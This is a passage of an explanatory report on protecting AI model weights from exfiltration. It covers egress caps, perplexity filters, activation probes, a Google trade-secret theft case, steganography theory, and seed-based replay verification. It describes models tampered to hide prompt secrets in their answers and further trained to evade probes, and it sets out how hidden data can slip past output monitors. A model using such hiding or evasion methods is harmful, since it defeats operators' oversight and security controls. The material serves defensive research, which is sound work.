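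Reading responses at the boundary also conflicts with another way of protecting weights. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that receive encrypted data, decrypt it only inside the chip and encrypt the results before the host computer can access them. This prevents both an intruder on the host and a monitor outside the chip from reading the data, unless the monitor has the key. A monitor with the key would need protection as strong as the accelerator's own.

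The operator could instead run the checks on the accelerator, but current hardware does not meet the draft's requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on a protected area of the host's main processor to isolate memory and verify code. Commercial chip makers also leave physical attacks out of their threat models, and current designs cannot stop someone from combining permitted operations into one that leaks data.

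### Message formats and matching requests

Once the monitor can read a message, it can check the format. A response from an AI service has a few fixed parts, such as an identifier, a count of tokens and the text. The monitor can reject a message that has an extra part, a count that doesn't match or bytes that don't decode to text. Thiergart and colleagues build their draft on a catalogue of controls from NIST, the US standards agency. The catalogue lists firewalls that do this kind of checking and suggests taking apart and reassembling headers, the routing information attached to a message, which would remove anything that doesn't belong there. Format checks catch files sent as files and crude misuse of a message's fields, but not forbidden content in a correctly formatted message.

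The monitor can also pair every response with a request. The gateway records each request, the account that sent it, and the maximum response length. The monitor checks that each request gets exactly one response, within that length and addressed to the same account, and flags any exceptions. The servers that run the model must not have access to the request log, or an intruder could add fake requests to match unauthorized responses.

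Pairing would make the fast theft described earlier, in which 10,000 servers each send 100 MB, much harder. At 2 bytes per token, 100 MB is 50 million tokens. If no response may exceed 10,000 tokens, each server must send 5,000 responses, and the whole theft requires 50 million matching requests. An accomplice could send them from paid accounts, but this would leave a trail. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, a terabyte of responses would cost $5 million, or about $310,000 if the thief first shrank the weights 16-fold.

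A baseline for outgoing traffic has to allow for busy days. Comparing the bytes that leave the cluster with the tokens billed removes the need for much of that allowance, because a busy day raises both. Stolen data can then leave only inside a genuine response to a genuine request, and finding it there requires inspecting the content.

### Content filters and perplexity

Traditional content filters, called data loss prevention systems, search outgoing messages for known material, such as copies of confidential files, labels that mark a document as internal, or strings formatted like passwords. They are mostly useful against careless leaks, since changing the form of the material can be enough to evade them. They are also poorly suited to detecting weights, which are billions of numbers that a thief could encode in many ways.

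Adam Karvonen's 2024 proposal, *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, doesn't depend on recognising the stolen material. A small language model reads all outgoing data as text and measures how predictable it is. The measure is perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens, and $p$ is the probability the small model assigned to each token based on the ones before it. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options for each token. If the four tokens of a short reply have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. Tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 65,536, the most that 2 bytes can distinguish, would have a perplexity of around 65,536 or higher. Raw weights sent as tokens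 would have a perplexity much closer to that of the random tokens than to that of the reply.

The filter can run after the responses have gone out, so customers don't have to wait for it. Karvonen argued that it could also tolerate many false alarms. If the operator let 100 MB of flagged data through each day, a 2 TB model (his figure for GPT-4) would take 20,000 days to leave that way.

In the running scenario, however, 100 MB is only 0.01% of a day's traffic. A small model predicts some honest responses badly, including chess moves, tables of figures, randomly generated passwords and text in rare languages. A 1% false-alarm rate would mean 10 GB of flagged data a day, and letting all of it through would allow the 100-day theft worked out earlier.

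Karvonen reported no experiments. The main objection in the comments on his post was that an operator who can show that text is predictable should simply compress it. The mathematics supports this. If the filter passes only text with a perplexity of $P$ or less, every $N$-token text that passes has a probability of at least $P^{-N}$ under the small model. The probabilities of all $N$-token texts add up to 1, so at most $P^N$ of them can pass, and choosing one conveys at most $\log_2 P$ bits per token, or 4 bits when $P = 16$. A thief who controlled every response could then get at most 250 GB a day past the filter, and would need at least four days to steal the weights instead of one.

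Compressing text with the same small model gives a tighter bound of the same kind. The filter's threshold has to be well above the perplexity of typical text to avoid constantly flagging legitimate responses, but a cap on compressed text can be close to the average. If legitimate text averaged 2 bits per token (a perplexity of 4), it would compress to 125 GB a day, and with a cap at that level the theft would take eight days. A simple byte counter can enforce the cap, so nobody has to trust the filter.

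The reply in the discussion was that the filter works best against a thief who controls only some of the machines, and that an operator can run it before compressing the text. This seems right. A filter can identify a misbehaving server when its text suddenly becomes strange, which a cap can't do. But the filter can't detect hidden data in text that reads naturally, a limit of text inspection in general.

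### Reading a model's activations

Some newer detectors examine a model's internals instead of its text. They are meant to catch a different kind of theft, in which somebody has tampered with a model so that its answers contain hidden copies of secrets from its prompts. For example, a bank might run an open model on its own computers, put customers' details in the prompts and publish some of the answers, without knowing that an outsider can decode the details from those answers.

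Perplexity is a good test for this kind of tampering when a model hides many bits per token, but a weak one at low rates, because ordinary fine-tuning changes perplexity too. Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026), in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, made models hide one bit per token, and in most cases the rise in perplexity stayed within the range typical of heavy fine-tuning. They also argue that a model could hide 10 bits per token without being detected. But their calculation is about how well the tampered model predicts ordinary text, while a filter measures how well an ordinary model predicts the tampered model's text. By the counting argument above, text that carried 10 bits per token would have a perplexity of at least about 1,000, which a filter should easily detect.

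Westphal and colleagues propose examining a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between a prompt and the next token. A tampered model has to process a secret to hide it, which can leave traces in the activations. The tester puts known secrets into prompts, records the activations while the model answers, and uses some of the recordings to train a probe, a small statistical model that predicts the secret from the activations. The tester then runs the probe on the remaining recordings and compares the result with that of the same procedure on an untampered copy of the model.

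With 1,000 secrets of 32 bits each, probes on the final layer of the tampered models read 95% to 100% of the bits correctly in most cases. On untampered models, their accuracy was about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. These probes require knowing how the model encodes its secrets. Another kind of probe tries to reconstruct the secret directly, without that knowledge. It also separated most tampered models from the originals, though less clearly.

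Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Now You (Still) See Me*, turned the second kind of probe into a yes-or-no test. They flagged a model only if the probe exceeded a threshold at every layer they tracked, and they set that threshold for a 5% false-positive rate. They tried two types of probe on five open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters.

| Tampered models and test prompts | Flagged by linear probe | Flagged by small neural network |
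|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tampering, varied prompts | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Further training to resist detection, varied prompts | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Same resistant models, prompts built on one sentence pattern | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The two probes missed different models, so together they flagged all five before the further training. The resistant models still delivered the complete secret in 58% to 79% of responses. Detection worked again when all the test prompts followed one sentence pattern, which removed variation that had been masking the secret. The further training did not prepare the models for this narrower test, so an attacker who expected it might do better.

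Five out of five is also a small sample, consistent with a true detection rate as low as 55%. The false-positive threshold is based on untampered models, but an operator would need to know how often the test flags honestly fine-tuned models.

These probes are of little direct use for detecting leaks of model weights. They test a whole model using secrets that the tester already knows, so they can't be used to judge a single message with unknown contents. They also wouldn't detect interference in the software that picks the tokens, because that software is outside the model. They are better suited to checking a model from an outside source before letting it read private data.

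### Detection rates and the Google case

Fewer figures have been published for the checks on traffic. Thiergart and colleagues recommend traffic analysis and monitoring for steganography alongside the cap, but give no detection rate for either. Anthropic's announcement that its systems can block traffic when bandwidth use looks unusual also gives no detection rate. The NIST control that the draft adopts requires the organisation to test regularly whether data can be exfiltrated. Tests on a cluster's own traffic, with the results broken down by the speed of the theft, would provide the missing detection rates.

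Court records give some idea of how well monitoring works against a real thief. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential documents about the company's AI chips and data-centre software to a personal account in 2022 and 2023. The case involved design documents rather than weights, and a company's internal network rather than a cluster's gateway, but Google had several of the defences described above.

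According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), a data loss prevention system monitored and logged certain transfers. Google also logged employees' activity on its network, including file transfers to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox. Automated tools and analysts reviewed login addresses and badge scans for signs such as an employee who seemed to be in two places at once. The indictment gives this sequence of events:

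| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 21, 2022 | Ding begins uploading files to a personal Google Cloud account |
| May 2, 2023 | The uploads to this account end, after more than 1,000 files |
| November 24, 2023 | Ding presents his own company to investors in Beijing |
| December 2, 2023 | Ding, in China, uploads more files to a second personal account, which Google detects |
| December 8, 2023 | Ding tells a Google investigator that he wanted evidence of his work, and signs a statement that he has deleted everything |
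| December 26, 2023 | Ding resigns |
| December 29, 2023 | Google learns of the Beijing presentation, searches his network history and finds the uploads of 2022 and 2023 |

Google found the first upload 19 months after it happened, in records it already had. The Wire China reports that a tip about Ding's activities in Beijing prompted the search.

The content filter missed the uploads because of how Ding had copied the documents. A Google security manager testified that the copying removed information identifying Google as the author (Eslinger, 2026, *Google Engineer Cut-And-Pasted To Evade Security, Jury Told*).

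The other checks would probably have missed them too. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. At the illustrative 100 KB per document used earlier, they total about 125 MB over nearly a year, or less than 400 KB a day, far too little to stand out against a volume baseline. A list of permitted destinations wouldn't have helped much, since the files went to Google's own cloud service.

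A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August and sentenced him on September 1 to a day less than a year in prison, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

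Google's best chance to limit the damage probably came on December 8, when it questioned Ding after catching one of his uploads. The indictment describes no search of his older records until three weeks later. Ding downloaded the stolen documents to his own computer after the interview but before he resigned, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. An operator that catches one suspicious transfer should immediately search the same person's or server's older records, because that transfer may be only the latest of many.

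## What inspection of outputs cannot detect

Google's content filter missed Ding's uploads because he had changed the form of the documents, and a better filter might have caught them. But no filter helps if a thief can make stolen data look exactly like text the model would have written anyway. Researchers worked out the theory of such hiding between the 1970s and the 2000s, mostly with spies, prisoners and treaty inspectors in mind. The theory also shows how much of the permitted text a thief can use without degrading it, a question that egress caps left open.

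### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives private data to a program that somebody else wrote. The program needs the data to do its job, but the customer doesn't want it to pass the data to the program's owner. The customer can use wrong answers as evidence for a complaint, but usually has no evidence of a leak.

Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three groups:

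- **Storage channels** are files or memory that the program can write and its owner can read later.
- **Legitimate channels** are messages the owner is supposed to get, such as the bill.
- **Covert channels** are things nobody meant to carry information, such as the program's effect on how busy the computer is.

The operator of an AI cluster is like Lampson's customer, a compromised server is like his untrusted program, and responses to users are a legitimate channel, like his example of a bill. Lampson thought a strict format could limit the information hidden in a bill to a few bits or tens of bits. A model's responses are much harder to restrict because users are paying for free-form text.

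Lampson's full solution was "masking", in which the caller decides everything that the program puts into a channel. For example, the caller would calculate the bill from published prices, and the program could only accept or refuse the job. Where masking was impractical, Lampson suggested accepting some leakage and putting a bound on it. Most of the defences described so far take this second approach.

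### The prisoners' problem

In 1978 the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The scheme's messages needed digital signatures that the Soviets could check and the Americans couldn't forge. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) traces the idea of a "subliminal channel" to the discovery that such signatures could carry extra information.

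*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) illustrates the trick with a monitoring station that sends encrypted reports out of a host country. The host decrypts each report and confirms that it contains exactly the agreed information. If every report has two valid encrypted forms, the host sees the correct report either way, but a receiver who can tell the forms apart learns one extra bit from which one arrived. In the two signature schemes the paper then examines, the hidden message could be as long as the open one.

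*The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (Simmons, 1984) illustrates the problem with two prisoners, Alice and Bob, who want to plan an escape. A warden reads everything they send each other and will put them in solitary confinement if anything looks like a code. Encryption would hide their plan but show that they had something to hide, so they need messages that look innocent.

The sender hides information by choosing between messages that the warden finds equally acceptable. A language model makes such a choice at almost every token. After "The sky is", for example, both "blue" and "grey" are acceptable.

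### The entropy bound

The rule that hidden data can't exceed the entropy of the text has a precise form. Let $M$ be the hidden message and $C$ the text that carries it. If the receiver can always recover $M$ from $C$ and a secret key, then

$$H(M) \le H(C)$$

Rinberg and colleagues prove this (with the right-hand side rounded up to a whole bit) from Shannon's source coding theorem, under which no code can record a random outcome in fewer bits, on average, than the outcome's entropy. Anyone with the key can recover the hidden message from the text, so the text is a record of the message and must take at least as many bits, on average, as the message's entropy.

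The bound applies to the text the thief actually sends. A thief who doesn't try to make the text look normal can send random tokens, which carry 16 bits each at 2 bytes per token. Inspection matters because it forces the thief to imitate normal text, which has much lower entropy.

If normal text has 1 bit of entropy per token, the running scenario's $5 \times 10^{11}$ tokens a day can hide at most $5 \times 10^{11}$ bits, or 62.5 GB, so stealing the full 1 TB of weights takes at least 16 days. This corresponds to a thief's share of $s = 1/16$ in the formula for time to exfiltrate under a cap. If the thief first shrinks the weights 16-fold, the minimum falls back to one day.

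Hiding the data also raises the cost for an accomplice who collects it through paid accounts. At the earlier illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, the responses would cost $80 million instead of $5 million. Shrinking the weights 16-fold would bring the cost back down to $5 million.

### How much entropy a response has

Compression tests by Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues give a rough upper estimate of the entropy of real responses. With matching adapters, the responses compressed to an average of about 1.4 bits per token. Converting the compression ratios for different topics in the same way gives about 0.8 bits per token for role-play and 1.7 for general chat.

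| Entropy per token | Most that can be hidden per day | Shortest time for full weights | Shortest time if weights shrink 16-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 bits | 6.25 GB | 160 days | 10 days |
| 0.8 bits | 50 GB | 20 days | 30 hours |
| 1 bit | 62.5 GB | 16 days | 1 day |
| 1.4 bits | 87.5 GB | 11 days | 17 hours |
| 1.7 bits | 106 GB | 9 days | 14 hours |

The figure of 11 days at 1.4 bits matches the result for an egress cap on text compressed with adapters because both calculations count the bits needed to record which response the model happened to produce. An operator who compresses text well and sets the cap at the compressed size therefore already has about as much protection as perfect inspection of the text could provide.

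The entropy depends strongly on the temperature setting. The 1.3 bits worked out earlier for the choice of "blue", "grey" or "clear" apply at a temperature of 1. The entropy falls to about 0.9 bits at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.2 bits at a temperature of 0.2, and rises to 1.5 bits at a temperature of 2.

The prompt affects entropy even more. Copying out a given paragraph leaves almost no room for variation, while a random ten-digit number has ten billion possible values and so carries 33 bits of entropy in a very short response. Rinberg and colleagues assume that an outside accomplice controls both the prompts and the temperature, so the average entropy across ordinary customers may understate the entropy of the accomplice's responses. An operator should also measure entropy for the most unpredictable responses that its service allows.

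### How well a detector can do

The entropy bound limits how much a thief can hide, but a detector might still catch the thief in the act. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, which he first presented in 1998, treats the detector's task as a statistical test. One probability distribution, $P_C$, describes honest messages, and another, $P_S$, describes messages with something hidden in them. The relative entropy between them measures how different they are:

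$$D(P_C \| P_S) = \sum_x P_C(x) \log_2 \frac{P_C(x)}{P_S(x)}$$

Suppose tampering changes the probabilities of "blue", "grey" and "clear" from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The relative entropy is about 0.1 bits.

Let $\alpha$ be the false-alarm rate and $\beta$ the chance that the detector misses a tampered message. For any detector at all, however much computing power it has,

$$\alpha \log_2 \frac{\alpha}{1-\beta} + (1-\alpha)\log_2\frac{1-\alpha}{\beta} \le D(P_C \| P_S)$$

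With a relative entropy of 0.1 bits and a false-alarm rate of 1%, no detector can catch more than about 10% of tampered messages. But relative entropy adds up over independent choices, so a hundred choices like this one total about 10 bits, and the formula then allows nearly certain detection.

If the relative entropy is zero, tampered and honest messages have identical distributions, so the detector flags both equally often. Collecting more messages doesn't help, because the total relative entropy over a hundred messages is still zero.

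Perfect imitation in Cachin's sense is hard to achieve. In *Provably Secure Steganography*, Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002) instead assumed a warden with realistic computing power. Their warden knows the hiding scheme, can study as much honest traffic as it likes, and can choose the messages Alice hides. It lacks only the secret key she shares with Bob. A scheme is secure if no efficient warden can tell hidden messages from honest traffic with more than a negligible advantage over guessing.

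Hopper and colleagues proved that secure schemes for hiding messages exist if and only if one-way functions do. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product seems to be hard. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but ordinary encryption and digital signatures depend on them. If a warden could always find hidden messages, secure encryption would be impossible too.

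The proof shows that detecting Alice's messages would require breaking the keyed function her scheme uses. The function's outputs look random to anyone without the key. If they really were random, her messages would follow the honest distribution exactly, and no test could detect them. A warden that does detect them must therefore have distinguished the function's outputs from random ones, which cryptographers believe nobody can do in a reasonable time.

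Rinberg and colleagues restate the theorem in a form that suits weight theft. For any efficient detector with a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$, some scheme has these properties:

- It hides nearly $H_{\min}$ bits, where $H_{\min} = -\log_2 p_{\max}$ and $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the most likely output.
- The receiver can almost always recover the message.
- The detector catches it with a probability of at most $\alpha + \delta$, where $\delta$ is the small chance of breaking the cryptography.

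The min-entropy, $H_{\min}$, is never larger than the ordinary entropy. For the choice of "blue", "grey" or "clear", the min-entropy is 0.74 bits and the ordinary entropy is 1.3 bits.

A detector that flags 1% of honest responses also flags about 1% of those tampered with under such a scheme. If one response in a thousand contains stolen data, about one flagged response in a thousand does too, so the security team would do about as well investigating responses at random. Lowering the detector's threshold raises the flag rates for honest and tampered responses together.

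This applies to perplexity filters and to any other detector that relies only on what normal text looks like, even if it can compute the exact probability of every possible response. Such detectors still catch careless thieves, but they can't close the channel.

### Imperfect imitation and the square-root law

A thief who can't imitate honest text perfectly can safely hide much less data, because the amount grows only with the square root of the traffic. Andrew Ker, a computer scientist at Oxford, showed this in 2007 for messages hidden in digital photographs. Nobody knows the exact probability distribution of photographs, so hiding anything in them tends to leave a statistical trace.

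The reason is that evidence accumulates. Suppose the thief tampers with a small fraction $r$ of $n$ tokens. The relative entropy per token is then roughly $kr^2$, where $k$ depends on how bad the imitation is, and the total is $nkr^2$. To keep this total below some safe level $\varepsilon$, the thief must choose

$$r \le \sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{kn}}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad rn \le \sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon n}{k}}$$

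With 100 times as much traffic, the thief can use only ten times as many tokens.

Suppose every token in the running scenario is a choice like "blue", "grey" or "clear", and the thief's tampering shifts the probabilities as in the example above, so $k$ is about 0.18. To keep the total relative entropy to 0.1 bits, the thief can use only about 530,000 of the day's $5 \times 10^{11}$ tokens, enough to hide about 100 KB. Over 100 days the total is 1 MB. A thief who imitated the probabilities perfectly could hide about 80 GB a day in the same text.

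An intruder on a server that runs a language model doesn't have to guess what normal text looks like, because the model computes the exact probability of every token before choosing one. The square-root law therefore gives little protection, and a cautious operator should assume the linear rate in the table above.

The law also holds only if the detector's estimate of the honest distribution is very precise. Suppose the operator knows how often honest text uses "clear" only to within 0.1 percentage points. A thief could then tamper with about 0.7% of tokens indefinitely without leaving that range, enough to leak over 600 MB a day. With a fixed error in the detector's baseline, the amount a thief can safely leak again grows in proportion to the traffic, though at a lower rate than with perfect imitation.

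### Assumptions behind the theorems

Hopper and colleagues assume that Alice can draw as many fresh samples of normal communication as she wants, including several possible continuations of the same conversation. They call this assumption the weakest point of their constructions. If Alice writes her own letters, she can't produce independent versions of the same letter on demand, and a real warden could exploit that.

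Even with this ability, if Alice can only draw samples, she needs many of them to hide a lot in each message. Dedić, Itkis and colleagues (2008) proved in *Upper and Lower Bounds on Black-Box Steganography* that the number of samples needed to hide $w$ bits per message is proportional to $2^w$. A highly secure and reliable scheme needs at least about 190 samples for 10 bits and 200 million for 30 bits. In 2009, Hopper, von Ahn and Langford published a longer version of their earlier work under its original title, which comes close to the best possible rate under the same kind of limit.

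Neither problem does much to stop an intruder on a model server, because the assumptions that look least realistic for human correspondence nearly hold for a language model. The intruder can run the same prompt any number of times and return to any point in a response. The server also has the full list of probabilities, and Dedić and colleagues note that schemes using such knowledge can be much more efficient.

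Some other assumptions are weaker:

**A shared secret key.** The intruder and the accomplice have to agree on one. This is easy if they planned the theft together.

The entropy bound assumes that the receiver recovers every bit correctly. A thief who tolerated errors in 1% of the bits could move about 9% more data, which would hardly change the times in the table.

The existence theorem applies only if the messages have some entropy, meaning that the model could have produced different ones. Apart from rounding errors, this condition fails for a model that always picks its top-scoring token, but most customers want to keep varied responses.

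The basic theorem assumes a passive warden, who reads messages but delivers them unchanged. Wartime postal censors also altered messages, crossing out long strings of digits and sometimes deleting innocent-looking sentences at random in case they carried a code. Hopper and colleagues proved that hidden messages can survive such interference if the warden can change each message only to a limited extent. A warden who could replace every message with a fresh, independent one would destroy the hidden information.

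An operator could have a trusted machine reword every response. This would remove information hidden in the choice of words but not in the choice of meaning. During the Second World War, a censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram. The reply, "is father dead or deceased?", suggested that the original wording had carried a hidden message. Rewording also takes computing time and can introduce mistakes, and customers may object to receiving text that their chosen model didn't write.

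### Removing the sender's freedom

The theorems also assume that the warden doesn't know which choice an honest sender would have made. This is the most useful assumption for an operator to make false. "Blue" and "grey" are both normal ways to finish the sentence, but if the warden knows that the honest answer was "grey", "blue" is evidence of tampering or an error.

Simmons's host country checked each report against what it expected. The check failed to detect hidden messages because the host knew what the report should say but not which encrypted form an honest sender would use. Lampson's masking would also have removed the sender's choice of encrypted form.

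Desmedt (1988), in *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature*, found a practical way to block hidden messages inside authenticated ones, five years after Simmons described the problem. An active warden sits between sender and receiver and mixes its own random numbers into the sender's. The receiver then gets random numbers whatever the sender chose, but can still confirm who sent the message. The warden can't forge messages, so the two sides only need to trust it not to help with a leak.

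Desmedt's scheme still lets the sender convey one bit by making the exchange fail, but the warden sees this and can respond. Information could also leave through message timing, which requires a separate defence.

Replay verification can remove the sender's freedom to hide data in a language model's responses. A response has perhaps 1 bit of entropy per token for a verifier without the sampling seed, but the entropy available for hiding data falls towards zero if the verifier has the seed.

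Even with the seed fixed, rounding errors leave some uncertainty about which token a model should output. Rinberg and colleagues found that about 2% of tokens remained undetermined in their experiments. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested attacks that used this uncertainty to carry about 0.007 to 0.05 bits per token. Some of these attacks were not detected within 250 responses.

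The seed also has to come from a machine that the intruder doesn't control, because a server that picks its own seeds can still choose between responses that would all pass the check.

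## Replaying responses with the same random seed

Rinberg and colleagues developed replay verification as a defence against weight theft in a 2025 paper, which they revised in March 2026. *DiFR*, a companion paper by an overlapping team (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), presents the same scoring method for customers who want to check whether a provider is running the model it advertises.

### The log and the verifier

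The API gateway logs the prompt, response, seed and exact model and code versions for every request. A verification server, isolated from the servers that handle customers' requests, picks log entries at random and recomputes the responses with a trusted copy of the model. The security team investigates any large discrepancies.

If we recompute a response by generating it again from the prompt, a single harmless difference would spoil the comparison with the original. For example, if the original begins "The sky is grey" and the replay begins "The sky is blue", the two texts continue from different sentences, and much of the rest won't match even if nobody has tampered with anything.

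The verifier avoids this by feeding the prompt and the logged response into the model together, instead of generating a new response. In one pass, called prefill, the model computes the scores for every position in the response. The verifier then repeats the random draw at each position and compares the result with the logged token. Because the scores at each position are based on the logged text before it, a mismatch at one token doesn't affect later comparisons.

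Prefill is also faster than generation, because the chips can work on all the positions at once instead of finishing each token before starting the next. Both teams put the gain at three to five times as many tokens per second. The verifier doesn't have to keep pace with customer requests either, because synchronised seeds let it check any logged request retroactively, as the ICML 2026 abstract of *DiFR* points out. An operator that catches one tampered response can therefore check everything the same server sent before it.

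Replaying responses also finds ordinary bugs, so operators have a reason to build the check even if they aren't worried about theft. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug at Anthropic that prevented the software from picking the most likely tokens and went unnoticed for weeks.

### Gumbel-Max sampling and near-ties

The running-totals method described earlier is one way to draw a token. Most modern software for running language models, including the widely used open-source program vLLM, uses Gumbel-Max sampling instead because it is faster on graphics chips. The software uses the seed to compute a random number $g_i$ for every token $i$ in the vocabulary, adds it to the token's score $z_i$ and picks the highest total:

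$$\hat{t} = \arg\max_i \,(z_i + T g_i), \qquad g_i = -\ln(-\ln u_i)$$

Here $T$ is the temperature and each $u_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The double logarithm gives the noise the distribution needed to select each token with the correct probability.

In the example of "The sky is", scores of 1.792 for "blue", 1.099 for "grey" and 0 for "clear" give probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1. The table shows the draw for two seeds.

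| Token | Score | Noise, seed A | Total, seed A | Noise, seed B | Total, seed B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 1.792 | −0.2 | 1.592 | −0.2 | 1.592 |
| grey | 1.099 | 0.7 | 1.799 | 0.5 | 1.599 |
| clear | 0.000 | 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.4 | 0.400 |

"Grey" wins both times, by 0.207 with seed A and by 0.007 with seed B. Suppose a second machine adds its numbers in a different order and gets a score of 1.802 for "blue" instead of 1.792. "Grey" still wins comfortably with seed A, but "blue" now wins with seed B, with a total of 1.602.

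Seed B has produced a near-tie, so if the log contains "blue" there, the verifier can't tell whether the server rounded differently or a thief chose the word. With seed A, "blue" would be hard to explain innocently.

### Scoring a mismatch

Counting mismatches would treat these two cases alike, so the verifier measures how badly the logged token lost. The Token-DiFR score of a logged token $t^*$ is the gap between its total and the winner's:

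$$\delta = (z_{\hat{t}} + T g_{\hat{t}}) - (z_{t^*} + T g_{t^*})$$

A matching token scores zero. "Blue" scores 0.207 with seed A and 0.007 with seed B, and "clear" scores about 1.4 with seed A. Karvonen and colleagues cap the score so that a few extreme values don't dominate the average.

Rinberg and colleagues convert the gap $\delta$ into a probability called the fixed-seed sampling likelihood. This is the chance that an honest server with this seed would have produced the logged token, allowing for rounding error. They estimate it by assuming that errors in the scores follow a bell curve. For two tokens, if the error in the gap has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the likelihood of the losing token is $\Phi(-\delta/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. With $\sigma = 0.01$, "blue" has a likelihood of about 25% with seed B and practically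 zero with seed A.

The method also works for software that uses running totals. The verifier places a narrow bell curve around the random draw and measures how much of the curve falls within the token's interval. In the earlier example, a draw of 0.72 is well inside the interval for "grey", which runs from 0.6 to 0.9. A draw of 0.595 is so close to the boundary that either "blue" or "grey" could be an honest output.

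### Catching text that looks normal

The best hiding schemes described above produce text with the same statistics as honest text. Karvonen and colleagues didn't test such a scheme, but they tested a close substitute, a server that used the wrong seed. That server's tokens come from the right distribution but are unrelated to the random draws the verifier expects.

Average cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity and the usual measure of predictability, did not reveal the wrong seed. It was 0.27 per token with either seed for Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters. The Token-DiFR score distinguished the correct seed from the wrong one almost perfectly given 100 tokens, and perfectly in the tests given 300. One response of ordinary length would therefore be enough to catch a thief who ignored the seed throughout, even though inspecting the text alone could not.

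Karvonen and colleagues report that over 98% of tokens match exactly between an honest server and the verifier, but a high match rate does not rule out tampering. Responses generated with the wrong seed also matched at 76% to 85% of positions, depending on the model, because one token is often so likely that nearly any seed would produce it. A thief who changes tokens only where several are plausible will leave most of the text intact.

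The match rate also depends on the equipment. The two 8-billion-parameter models matched at about 99% of positions on every honest setup. Qwen3-30B-A3B varied much more:

| Setup of the honest server | Exact matches | Gap that covers 99.9% of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Same chips and software as the verifier | 99.9% | 0.01 |
| Model split across four chips | 98% | 0.7 |
| Older type of chip | 97% | 4.0 |
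| Different software | 95% | 5.2 |

A verifier that tolerated a gap of 4 would accept any of the three words in the worked example. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its parts. Small rounding differences, or other requests processed at the same time, can change which parts it uses. Many of the largest models have this design, so an operator who wants a tight check needs a verifier that closely matches the production servers. An operator with several types of chip may need a verifier for each.

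Even with matching equipment, a busy commercial service may be less predictable than a laboratory one. Rinberg and colleagues sent the same prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times with a fixed seed and merged the responses into a tree that branched wherever they differed. About 5% of the points in the tree split in two, and 0.2% split into more than two branches. When the team ran Llama-3.1-8B on its own machines, only 0.2% of the points split.

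### How much can pass the check

Any position where the verifier accepts more than one token gives a thief some room. Rinberg and colleagues don't try to guess how a thief would use that room. They count the accepted tokens instead. If $L_t(i)$ is the fixed-seed sampling likelihood of token $i$ at position $t$, the verifier accepts the set

$$A_t(\tau) = \{\, i : L_t(i) \ge \tau \,\}$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that the operator chooses. A choice between $|A_t|$ tokens conveys at most $\log_2 |A_t|$ bits, so a whole response can carry at most

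$$\sum_t \log_2 |A_t(\tau)|$$

bits. With a threshold of 1%, the verifier in the worked example accepts only "grey" for seed A, which leaves zero bits, and accepts "grey" and "blue" for seed B, which leaves one. A response of 500 tokens with ten two-way near-ties could carry 10 bits. If the thief could send any tokens at all, it could carry about 8,000.

The likelihood estimate isn't perfect. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, it gave the worst possible rating to about 0.1% of tokens that the model had sampled correctly. An operator who ignored such tokens would be letting a thief send anything from the vocabulary at those positions, at about 16 bits each. To reduce this leak, the verifier also checks the token's rank, meaning its place in the model's list of scores before the software adds noise. Honest tokens nearly always rank near the top. Each token then falls into one of three classes:

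| Class | Likelihood | Rank | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | At or above the threshold | Any | $\log_2 \lvert A_t \rvert$ bits |
| Suspicious | Below the threshold | Within the top $R$ | $\log_2 R$ bits |
| Dangerous | Below the threshold | Outside the top $R$ | About 16 bits |

With $R = 8$, the value used for the main result, a suspicious token can carry at most 3 bits, so the verifier can tolerate a few of them and raise an alarm only for dangerous tokens.

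### The experiment and its headline figure

Rinberg and colleagues took 500 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and generated up to 500 tokens for each. They used four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, run with vLLM at a temperature of 1. They tried many combinations of threshold and noise level, and for each one they measured how many honest tokens the verifier would wrongly class as dangerous and how much information a thief could still send.

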